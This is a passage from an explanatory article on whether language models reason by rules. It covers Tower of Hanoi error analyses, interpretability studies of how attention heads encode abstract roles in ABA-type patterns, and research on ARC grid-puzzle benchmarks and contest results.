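| Discs | Moves | Independent mistakes | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 255 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 511 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With accumulating noise, a solver that almost always succeeds with seven discs fails nine times out of ten with ten. Its grasp of the puzzle is the same in both cases, though on a graph the drop would look like a sudden collapse of reasoning.

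Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. One task was a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied. The formula fitted well overall, but it failed completely on one task until they changed the problem. Because the formula has two adjustable numbers for each model and task, a good fit is only moderate evidence for the explanation behind it.

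The positions of the first wrong moves are harder to explain. If mistakes were independent and occurred on one move in a thousand, the failed eight-disc runs would go wrong around move 120 on average, not 40 or 50. If noise accumulated, the first mistake should come even later, unless the reasoning before the answer had already added most of the noise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 with ten. Its accuracy per move therefore seems to have dropped on larger puzzles, which is the best remaining evidence for the Apple group's view. The drop may also be related to models writing shorter reasoning as the puzzles grow.

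### Mistakes that voting can and cannot fix

Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer should help if its errors are random slips, but not if it has the wrong rule, because then it will give the same wrong answer each time.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh request that contained only the current position. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step, up to 12 discs. With 8% errors on every move, it would almost never finish ten discs. But suppose it keeps answering until one answer leads by $k$ votes. If its errors are independent, the chance of accepting a wrong move is at most

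$$\frac{1}{1 + (0.92/0.08)^k},$$

or about 1 in 1,500 for a lead of three and 1 in 17,500 for a lead of four. The chance of a flawless ten-disc run rises to 51% and then 94%. In 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used this kind of voting to solve the 20-disc puzzle, more than a million moves, without an error. So for this puzzle, most of the errors that remain when a model takes one step at a time are slips.

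The same method did much worse on Checkers Jumping, another of the Apple group's puzzles, in which two rows of counters must change places by sliding and jumping. With 15 counters a side, it takes 255 moves, as many as the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. The models made almost no errors on most steps, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time, so adding votes made the wrong move more likely to win. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 counters a side, 16% with 12 and none with 13.

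Pushkin and Abbé then had the models predict eight moves ahead when their first answers disagreed, and combined the predictions made from neighbouring positions. This raised o4-mini's success with 13 counters to 76%. GPT-5.2 went from never solving the 15-counter version to solving it every time. Different models got stuck on largely different steps, so the steps were not hard in themselves. The models had the right rule in the prompt and could apply it almost everywhere, but they consistently misapplied it in a few positions, so neither random slips nor a missing rule explains their brittleness.

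These tests ran GPT-5.2, which is no longer among the strongest models, at low reasoning effort. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses nine puzzles and models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. It attributes the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to a limit on how long a model can keep track of the position.

Some builders avoid this limit by giving a model the goal stack that psychologists had taken out of their theories. In *Planning with Transformers* (2026), the model receives one instruction at a time. Given "move three discs from peg 1 to peg 3", it writes three smaller instructions: move two discs to peg 2, move disc 3 to peg 3, and move the two discs onto disc 3. The next prompt contains only the first of these, and the stack stores the others perfectly, so the model doesn't have to remember them. The format of the instructions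 also supplies much of the recursion.

A changed rule would be a better test of whether a model has the recursion itself. Suppose discs may move only between neighbouring pegs, so that none can go straight from the first peg to the third. The solver now has to move the smaller discs to the third peg, move the largest to the middle, bring the smaller ones back, move the largest to the third peg, and move the smaller ones on top of it. The number of moves becomes

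$$M(n) = 3M(n-1) + 2 = 3^n - 1.$$

Under the new rule, three discs need 26 moves, so a solver that gets 99.9% of moves right would make no mistakes 97% of the time. A model that recited the usual three-disc solution would break the rule on its first move. This variant is also a textbook exercise, so an experimenter would do better to invent a less familiar rule and keep the puzzle just as short.

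## What has been found inside language models that solve abstract patterns

A wrong move in the Tower of Hanoi could mean that a model lacks the rule or that it made a mistake applying it. Some researchers have therefore looked inside language models for computations that work like rules.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A symbol system explains this easily, because "loves" has two slots and any name can fill either one. The neural networks of the time had no slots and learned associations between particular inputs and outputs, so a network might handle one sentence and fail on the other.

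*Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. A network that cannot explain systematicity is not an adequate theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a symbol system is not an alternative to a symbol system. Several researchers soon proposed networks meant to escape the dilemma, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether they did.

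Patterns such as ABA make Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument testable. "Ga ti ga" and "li na li" both follow ABA, because the third syllable repeats the first. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants who had heard such patterns could tell them from ABB patterns made of new syllables. An association between "ga" and "ti" doesn't help with new syllables. The rule needs a variable that stands for whatever came first. If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, a network should either fail when arbitrary new words fill the pattern or contain something that works as a variable.

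### Attention heads

Language models are built from a kind of network called a transformer, which turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates that list in a series of layers. Most layers contain attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. For each position, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, for every earlier position. Where the query and key match well, the head copies that earlier position's value, a third list, to the current position. Training determines what the queries, keys and values contain. Llama 3.1 70B, the Meta model behind Centaur, has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads in all.

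The best-understood kind is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the sequence ABCAB as an example. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so the record at C is B. At the second B, the induction head matches B to that record, attends to C and predicts that C comes next.

An induction head cannot complete ABA with new words, because a new word has no earlier occurrence to copy from. Transformers can do better in principle. Smolensky et al. (2025), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, compiled symbolic programs into a type of transformer and showed that this type can compute anything a computer can. But they point out that their work concerns what transformers can compute, not what transformers learn.

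### From words to roles and back

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied what models learn. The group includes Taylor Webb, who led the study of GPT-3's analogies. One of their prompts gives the examples "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", then "ks ixe" and a blank. The answer is "ks", because the third item repeats the first. The items are random tokens, so nothing the model has read about them can help. Llama 3.1 70B solved 95% of such problems after two examples. According to Yang and colleagues, it does this in three stages.

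In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads act on the last token of each example. In an ABA example, the query at the second iac matches the key at the first iac because the tokens are the same. The head then copies a value that mainly encodes the first iac's position in the example, not the token itself. The result is a code for "same as the first item", or role A, which is nearly the same for iac as for ptest. In an ABB example, the last token matches the second, and the head produces role B.

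In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads act at the end of the prompt, where the answer goes. They attend to the last item of each complete example. That item has role A in both examples, so the heads predict that the missing item also has role A, but not which word it is.

In the later layers, retrieval heads use role A to attend to ks, the item with that role in the unfinished example, and copy it to the output. This works only if the model has already linked role A to ks, as a Soar rule links a variable to a value. Yang and colleagues assume that the model makes this link by a mechanism found in earlier research.

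### Swapping the roles

To test whether these heads cause the answer, the researchers built pairs of prompts from the same words:

| | First example | Second example | To complete | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA prompt | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB prompt | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

The last word of each example is the same in both prompts, but its role changes from A to B. The researchers ran the ABB prompt, saved a head's output at those last words and inserted it while the model processed the ABA prompt. If the output represents the word, the swap should change nothing. If it represents the role, the model should now lean towards ixe, the answer that ABB would give. They measured the effect of each head as

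$$s = (z'_{\text{ixe}} - z'_{\text{ks}}) - (z_{\text{ixe}} - z_{\text{ks}}),$$

where $z$ is the model's score for a word before the swap and $z'$ is its score afterwards.

A small share of the heads had values of $s$ reliably above zero, mostly in the early layers, as predicted. The same swap at the end of the prompt identified the symbolic induction heads in the middle layers. To find retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the last two words, which changes the word to fetch but not its role.

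They also disabled heads, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they disabled random heads, or the least important heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them to get the same result.

The role codes still contain traces of the words. Yang and colleagues checked whether the heads gave similar outputs for prompts with the same role or for prompts with the same word. For the symbol abstraction heads, the pattern of similarity had a correlation of 0.56 with the pattern expected from roles and 0.24 with the pattern expected from words. For the symbolic induction heads, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.03. However, a simple classifier trained to tell role A from role B on one set of words was right 98% of the time on entirely different words. The model therefore has a code for the role that does not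 depend on the word, mixed with some information that does.

Yang and colleagues tested 13 open models from four families. All the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models were nearly perfect with ten examples and had all three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models did badly and showed little sign of symbol abstraction heads. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma 2 has 2 billion, so training probably explains the difference more than size does.

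### Where the roles stay tied to content

Fodor and Pylyshyn could take this result as support for their view, since the networks succeed by developing something like symbols. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) also describes the result as a learned form of variable binding. But it is evidence against the stronger view that someone has to build the symbols in.

Llama 3.1 70B also used the three stages on harder tasks, letter strings in which the last letter moved forward (ijk to ijl) or the first moved back (jkl to ikl), but there the stages seem to do only part of the computation. The retrieval heads seem to fetch only the original letter. Later parts of the network, which do not use attention, then turn it into its successor or predecessor. The roles determine which letter changes, while the order of the alphabet probably comes from stored knowledge. If so, reordering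 the alphabet would leave the roles intact but make the final step fail. Yang and colleagues used only the ordinary alphabet, so they did not test this.

On verbal analogies, different relations relied on different symbolic induction heads. The heads' effects on synonym problems correlated at −0.63 with their effects on antonym problems, whereas the correlation between the two letter-string changes was 0.57. A Soar rule with a variable in it, by contrast, works the same way whatever the variable stands for.

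Human reasoning is not perfectly abstract either. Yang and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people reason better about some content than other content, even when the logical form is the same.

### A code for "antonym" but not for "next"

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, set a stricter test of abstraction. An abstract code for "antonym" should be the same whether the prompt is in English, in French or in multiple-choice form. They scored each attention head in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B by how similar its outputs were for prompts with the same relation, whatever the format. They call the sum of the three highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

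Concept vectors for the same verbal relation had an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, where 1 would mean identical. The researchers compared them with function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of the attention heads that most affect the answer. Inserting the function vector for antonyms into a prompt containing only "fast:" can make a model write "slow". But function vectors for multiple-choice prompts were similar whatever the relation.

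Opiełka and colleagues found no such shared code for "next" and "previous". Some of their prompts used familiar lists, such as Monday to Tuesday or seven to eight, and others asked for the item just before or after a star in a jumbled row. No head scored above 0.16 for these concepts, while the best head for verbal relations scored 0.75. Yet the 70B model got 98% right on the lists and 62% on the rows. The researchers conclude that it uses a separate method for each kind of prompt, and they connect this to its failure on reordered alphabets.

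That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the evidence. The day after Monday and the item to the right of a star are less alike than an English antonym and a French one, so a shared code would require more abstraction. The method also detects only codes that show up in simple comparisons of a head's outputs, as the researchers acknowledge. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, found a related limitation in a different kind of concept vector. In mathematics, these vectors captured how closely two concepts were related but not which one included the other, although the model did represent that direction. "Next" and "previous" differ only in direction, so a similar limitation could keep the method from detecting them.

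The prompt also makes a large difference. Llama 3.1 70B solved 35% of the letter-string puzzles in the ordinary alphabet in this study, which showed it the alphabet and one example. It solved 99% of the successor puzzles from Yang and colleagues, which gave two examples.

Opiełka and colleagues compared 168 right answers with 132 wrong ones and found that concept vectors sometimes held the correct relation in both groups. Some of the wrong answers may have been reasonable, because a word can have several antonyms and the scoring accepted only one. Still, a model can represent a relation without using it, which matters for anyone who judges a model's abilities by inspecting its internals.

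### The heads that drive the answer

In a follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families on seven relations. They ranked each model's attention heads twice, by their effect on the answer and by how consistently they encoded the relation across formats. The two top-20 lists shared between zero and four heads.

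They then gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with a query word. For "salty", the model preferred the French translation, at 49%, to "sweet", at 2%. The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points, when they added a vector for "antonym" taken from prompts in each format:

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
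|---|---|---|
| English, open question | sweet, +56 | sweet, +49 |
| French, open question | su (the start of a French word), +31 | sweet, +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | sweet, +35 |

The function vector transferred the language or layout of its source along with the relation, while the concept vector transferred only the relation. But concept vectors usually had smaller effects, and they did little unless the relation was already present in the prompt.

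Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors depend on the format of the prompt. Yang and colleagues report that their symbolic induction heads are essentially the heads that produce function vectors (the scores for the two kinds of head had a correlation of 0.86). So the role codes that drive the answer may depend on the prompt's format but not on its words. Yang and colleagues used one format for each task, so their tests could not have revealed a dependence on format.

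It is also unclear what the concept vectors are for. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that one set of heads may detect the relation and pass it to a second set that produces the answer. Alternatively, the detecting heads may be a backup the model rarely needs. In that case, the model's most abstract description of a problem would contribute little to solving it.

### Varied data, not special machinery

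Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked why networks develop role codes. They trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules and varied the training data. To detect a role code, they replaced the average activity for one role with the average for the other and counted how often the network then gave the other rule's answer.

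This never happened with a vocabulary of 50 words, happened 5% of the time with 100 words, and happened almost every time with 500 or more. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate for 100 words from 5% to 95%. Networks with small vocabularies first solved the task using simple statistics about the words, and developed role codes only after much longer training.

In another experiment, each word filled only one role during training, so a network could learn which words were As and which were Bs without learning the rule. Networks scored almost perfectly on ordinary test problems, but those with a vocabulary of 100 failed when the researchers reversed the words' roles. They had learned this shortcut, which the ordinary problems could not reveal.

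The design of the network mattered much less. Role codes appeared even in a plain network with no attention, though it took about twice as long to learn the task. This is the most direct answer so far to the claim that networks need built-in variables. However, it covers only a toy task, and the small transformers developed only the symbol abstraction heads and applied the rule by a different method from the large models. Design may matter more on other tasks. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant et al., 2025) found that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, can develop approximate number variables, while shallow transformers learn very different solutions.

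### From these models to others

Even models of similar age and ability can do the same task differently. *HeadMem* (2026) examined attention heads that find relevant passages in long texts. In Llama and Mistral models, these heads attend to the token after one that matches the question, as induction heads do. In Qwen2.5, they attend to the matching token itself. Both kinds of head miss passages that share no words with the question.

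The internals of language models also change between generations. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes research finding that neurons that respond to several languages become more common in successive generations, and that disabling them does more damage. A newer model might therefore have codes that Llama 3.1, from 2024, lacks, including one for "next".

There is less evidence on models that write out their reasoning. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) disabled heads that fetch items from a long list while Qwen and Gemma models reasoned about it. On one task, Qwen's accuracy was 10.9% with 128 of these heads removed and 98.1% with 128 random heads removed. So a limited set of heads can still matter a great deal when a model writes out its steps. But the task was finding and counting items, not inferring a rule. A reasoning model can also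 write "the third item repeats the first" and then follow that sentence. Part of the abstraction would then be in the text and not in the heads.

Swapping activity between prompts requires access to a model's internal numbers, which the companies behind the strongest models do not publish. Those companies could run the ABA test. They could also insert the role code from a plain prompt into a multiple-choice one, to test whether the heads that drive the answer depend on the layout.

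## ARC grid puzzles: right answers and the rules behind them

The tests on ABA and ABB reused the same few rules and changed only the words. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet published in 2019 alongside *On the Measure of Intelligence*, each puzzle has its own rule, and the solver gets only a few examples of it.

Each ARC puzzle gives example pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell of the answer right. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes puzzles with a median of three example pairs, grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, ten colours and two attempts per test grid. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which children typically acquire before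 age four.

### Three rules for one puzzle

Software normally receives the grids as digits, with 0 for the black background and another digit for each colour. A very small puzzle might look like this:

```
        Pair 1                  Pair 2                Test
  before     after        before     after        before    after
  0 3 3 0    0 0 0 0      2 2 2 0    0 0 0 0      0 8 8 0     ?
  0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
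  6 6 6 0    6 6 6 0      0 0 5 5    0 0 5 5      0 4 4 0
```

In the first pair, a green bar (3) disappears and the magenta bar (6) below it stays. In the second, a red bar (2) disappears and a gray one (5) stays. Length can't be the reason, because the shorter bar disappears in the first pair and the longer one in the second. Most people would say "remove the upper bar", so the cyan bar (8) goes and the yellow one (4) stays.

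But two other rules fit both pairs. The first, "blank every row except the last", gives the right answer here but would fail on a taller grid where the lower bar isn't in the last row. The second, "remove the bar with the smaller number", fits because 3 is less than 6 and 2 is less than 5, but it removes the yellow bar and gets the test wrong. Someone looking at the coloured grid would not think of this rule, because green isn't less than magenta. A careful designer would add a third pair to exclude both rules. Without it, a right answer can't show whether the solver was thinking about bars or rows.

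### Hidden puzzles

Chollet's stricter sense of generalization requires problems that are new to the developer as well as to the system. If all the puzzles were public, a developer could write a rule for each one, and a language model could have been trained on the solutions. ARC therefore keeps some of its puzzles hidden.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025 as the successor to the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that its makers dropped every puzzle that brute-force search could solve, and that most of the new puzzles combine two or more rules. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 1,000 public training puzzles, 120 public evaluation puzzles and two hidden sets of 120 each, one private and one semi-private. No third party has seen the private set. The semi-private set is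 less secure, because companies may have received its puzzles when the organisers tested their models over the internet.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, runs a yearly contest. Entrants submit software without seeing the hidden puzzles, and the organisers run it without internet access, so it can't use a stronger model elsewhere. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) gives the limits as four graphics processors and 12 hours for all 240 hidden puzzles.

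At least two people from the general public solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle before it went into a hidden set. This shows that people can solve the puzzles, but not that a typical person would solve most of them. On the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, people averaged 64%.

### Asking for the rule

Mitchell's group has studied for several years whether right answers on such puzzles come from the intended idea. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), by Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Mitchell, groups its puzzles around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for 480 tests in all. The puzzles are deliberately easy for people, so that a failure is evidence about the solver's grasp of the concept. In the first results, which *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) summarizes,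 people scored 91%, the program that had won an earlier ARC contest scored 52%, and GPT-4 scored 25%.

Two years later, the best models scored about as well as people. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three of them, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for the answer and the rule in words. The researchers sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule used the idea the puzzle was about, an unintended rule fitted the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule did not fit them. For comparison, they also sorted the rules people had written in the 2023 study.

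One puzzle asks the solver to remove the top and bottom objects. A person gave this rule, and Claude gave essentially the same one. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fits the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude proposed taking the rarest colours, sorting them by number and returning the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

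When the models received the grids as digits and could run Python code, about 27% of the right answers from both o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 19% of Claude's. For people, the figure was about 7%.

The gap between people and models is less certain than it appears from these figures. For about 19% of people's right answers, the researchers could not classify the rule because it was unclear or missing. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, the figure for people would rise from 7% to 26%, about the same as for o3. That is unlikely, since someone who writes a vague rule may still have the right idea, but the true figure could be well above 7%. Nobody collected rules from people who got the answer wrong.

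People also saw coloured pictures, whereas the models saw digits, which offer shortcuts that pictures don't. Beger and colleagues accept that people given digits might use the same shortcuts, though nobody has tested this. They question whether a high score shows humanlike abstraction, a conclusion researchers had drawn from scores on digits.

Whether a rule counts as unintended is also partly a matter of judgment. For one puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini proposed deleting a magenta cell if it touches a black area that reaches the edge of the grid. "Connected to the edge" is a reasonable definition of "outside" and works for containers of any shape, though the researchers treat the rule as a substitute for the concept of containment. Its weakness is that it deals with cells instead of objects. If a solid three-by-three magenta block were outside the container, the rule would delete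 the rim and leave the centre cell, which touches no black. The rule based on colour numbers, by contrast, has nothing to do with the intended concept.

The models' rules generally dealt with cells, rows and values, while people's more often mentioned objects, lines and squares. The stated rules seem to be fairly good evidence of how a model got its answer, since they matched the grid it produced more than 90% of the time. But on a subset of 48 tests that each model took three times, the rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases, so one odd rule is weak evidence of what a model can do.

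### Pictures instead of digits

The same models did far worse with pictures:

| | Right answer, digits | Right answer, pictures | Intended rule, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not comparable |

The figure for people counts only first attempts, which is probably why it is lower than the 91% in the 2023 study. When the puzzles were shown as pictures, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they gave the right answer. Gemini stated the rule about four times as often as it answered correctly. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or mixed up colours. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49% of o3's attempts and 77% of Gemini's.

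So a score can overstate or understate how often a model has the right idea. With digits, some correct answers came from the wrong idea, and with pictures, models in many cases had the right idea but could not see the grid well enough to use it. SME did not face this second problem because a person had already described the situation. Beger and colleagues tested models from 2025, which are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and have not repeated the analysis on newer models.

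### Ten test grids per puzzle

An unintended rule may work on one test grid and fail on the next, so adding test grids makes such a rule easier to detect. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a generator that builds puzzles from three parts: a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action to perform on them. They used it to make 1,600 new puzzles on ConceptARC's 16 concepts and checked every puzzle by hand. Each puzzle has three example pairs and ten test grids.

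Mondorf and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. If it had solved either all or none of the grids in each puzzle, it would have solved all ten in about 63% of the puzzles. If each grid had had an independent 63% chance of being right, it would have solved all ten in about 1%. The actual 23% lies between these, so the model only partly grasped many puzzles. It may have had a rule that covered only some of the grids, or had the right rule but applied it unreliably. The researchers did not collect stated rules, which might have distinguished these explanations.

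The model did best on spatial concepts, with 83% on "center", and worst on concepts that require comparing or counting, with 36% on "same and different" and 33% on "count". The language models averaged 31% on the new puzzles and 54% on the original ConceptARC. The new puzzles may be harder, or the models may have seen the old ones, which have been public since 2023.

A much smaller network, trained from scratch on the example pairs of these same puzzles, solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles when it had three pairs per puzzle and in 58% when it had 24, more than any of the language models. This is some evidence that partial rules come from having too few examples. More examples rule out more unintended rules, as a third pair would in the puzzle with the bars. But the extra pairs also gave the network more practice, which may explain part of the gain.

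Mondorf and colleagues also compared Qwen's internal activity on different puzzles. In the middle layers, 73% of the time (chance is 50%), the activity was more similar for two puzzles with the same action, such as recolouring or moving, than for two with different actions. For puzzles with the same way of selecting objects, the figure was only 58%. So the model seems to represent what to do more clearly than which objects to do it to, and the rule about colour numbers in the bars puzzle goes wrong in how it selects objects. The link between the activity and the model's answers is only suggestive, because the researchers did not alter the activity to see whether the answers changed.

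### The colour code nobody mentioned

A model can't memorize the answers to hidden test puzzles, but it can still learn a great deal about puzzles of the same kind. Chollet and colleagues call the result knowledge-dependent overfitting. Ordinary overfitting makes a model do badly on new examples because it has learned its training examples too closely. In knowledge-dependent overfitting, the model does well on the hidden puzzles because they closely resemble the public ones, so its score overstates how well it would do on less familiar problems.

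In one test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model that reasons at length, the prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model nevertheless wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Green and magenta are ARC's standard colours for 3 and 6, so the model's training text must have contained a lot of ARC material.

Knowing that ARC's digits stand for colours can help a model even if it doesn't know the answers. The model then knows that the digits' numerical order means nothing, so it has less reason to try a rule like "remove the bar with the lower number". A system that had never seen ARC would have to work this out. Chollet and colleagues can't say how much such knowledge raises scores, or whether companies trained on ARC puzzles deliberately.

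Experimenters could test whether a model has overfitted to the usual digits by changing which digit stands for which colour or replacing the digits with other symbols, much as Hodel and West reordered the alphabet. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues indicate such overfitting on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts with a small, randomly initialized network for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone, so none of its success can come from exposure to other puzzles. It solves only 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

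### From 24% to 91%

The first contest, in 2020, went to programs that searched for a short sequence of hand-written operations that would turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes several years of slow progress after that. Scores then rose quickly:

| When | Puzzles | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, private | Best contest entry | about 54% |
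| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | OpenAI's o3, preview version | 88% |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, private | Best contest entry (NVARC) | 24.03% |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, private | Best contest entry (Yi-Chia Chen) | 91.25% |

Claude Opus 4.5's score comes from ARC Prize (2025) and GPT-6.2's from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists a score of 98.5% for GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-1. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed the contest's 85% target. Both the strongest commercial models and open software on modest hardware are therefore close to solving ARC-AGI-2.

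Two researchers at NVIDIA built NVARC, the 2025 winner, by fine-tuning a language model with about 4 billion parameters. They generated large numbers of artificial puzzles to train it on and also used test-time training, in which the model trains briefly on the example pairs of each new puzzle before it answers. The 2024 winner had also used test-time training, along with altered copies of the examples. If the alterations include shuffling the colours, "remove the upper bar" still fits the examples but the rule about lower numbers does not.

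By 2026, language models could write programs well enough for a different approach. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private puzzles. Frieder compressed an open model with 176 billion parameters to fit the contest hardware. Several copies of the model separately write and test programs that transform the grids. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder credits the score to many design and training choices, not to any one component.

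Testing a program on the example pairs can't distinguish between rules that fit all of them. In the bars puzzle, programs for all three rules would pass, but on the test input two would give one answer and the third would give another. Because the contest allows two guesses, a system could submit both answers and get full marks without deciding which rule was right. The scores are still useful, because a system has to find a rule that fits, and on most puzzles that is the hard part. But they are weaker evidence of which idea the system used than a stated rule would be.

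The 2026 winners solved puzzles that neither they nor their software had seen, so they meet Chollet's stricter standard for these puzzles. But the private puzzles have the same makers and format as the public ones. The Technion contest on predicting people's choices had the same limitation, and its accuracy fell sharply when the kind of task changed. ARC Prize has since moved to interactive games with unstated rules in ARC-AGI-3.

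### A program without a neural network

Case and Danger (2026) built AlexNot to see how far a program could get on ARC-AGI-2 without a neural network. It scored 13.33% on the 120 public evaluation puzzles, equivalent to solving 16 of them. Each puzzle took about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035, compared with $0.20 for NVARC. Case and Danger compare AlexNot's score with the top three contest scores of 2025, the lowest of which was 12.64%. This makes AlexNot look somewhat better than it is, because the contest scores come from private puzzles, while anyone can look at the public ones when building a program.

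AlexNot looks for the program that compresses the examples best. The general idea is to choose the program that minimizes

$$L(\text{program}) + L(\text{errors}),$$

where the first term is the length of the program and the second is the length of the corrections needed to turn its output into the true answer. A program that copied out both "after" grids cell by cell would make no errors but would be long. "Do nothing" is very short but needs corrections for every cell of the missing bars. "Remove the upper bar" is short and needs no corrections, so it wins.

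That program is hard to find. A language with 100 possible steps allows 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step programs, and most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several rules. AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, repeatedly altering its more promising programs and keeping the better results. Hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge guide the search towards steps that seem relevant to the grids.

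Much like the concepts in Copycat's Slipnet, these pattern-matchers give the program a fixed stock of ideas that a person chose and help it decide which ones to try on a problem. The length of a candidate program also depends on the words available, as SME's analogies did. The intended rule for the bars is short in a language with a step for "upper object", but if the language could only refer to cells and compare colour numbers, "remove the lower number" might be shorter, and the search would choose it.

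AlexNot differs from the older programs in who chose the problems. Evans wrote ANALOGY for a known kind of test question, and Copycat's builders designed both the program and the puzzles. Case and Danger wrote their pattern-matchers for puzzles that other people had made, many of them hidden. They could do this because Chollet had already announced that every rule would use core knowledge, so a builder could know which concepts to include without seeing the puzzles. If a problem needed a concept outside core knowledge, AlexNot would be missing it, just as Copycat had no concept for the two-letter steps in ace.

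Some newer systems can add to their own concepts. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes one by Eric Pang, in which a language model writes programs, stores the promising ones in a library and draws on them for later puzzles. It scored 26.0% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Mitchell and Marshall wanted Copycat's concepts to grow with experience, and Pang's system comes closer to that. But its language model had already learned many ideas in training, so the system did not have to invent them from nothing.

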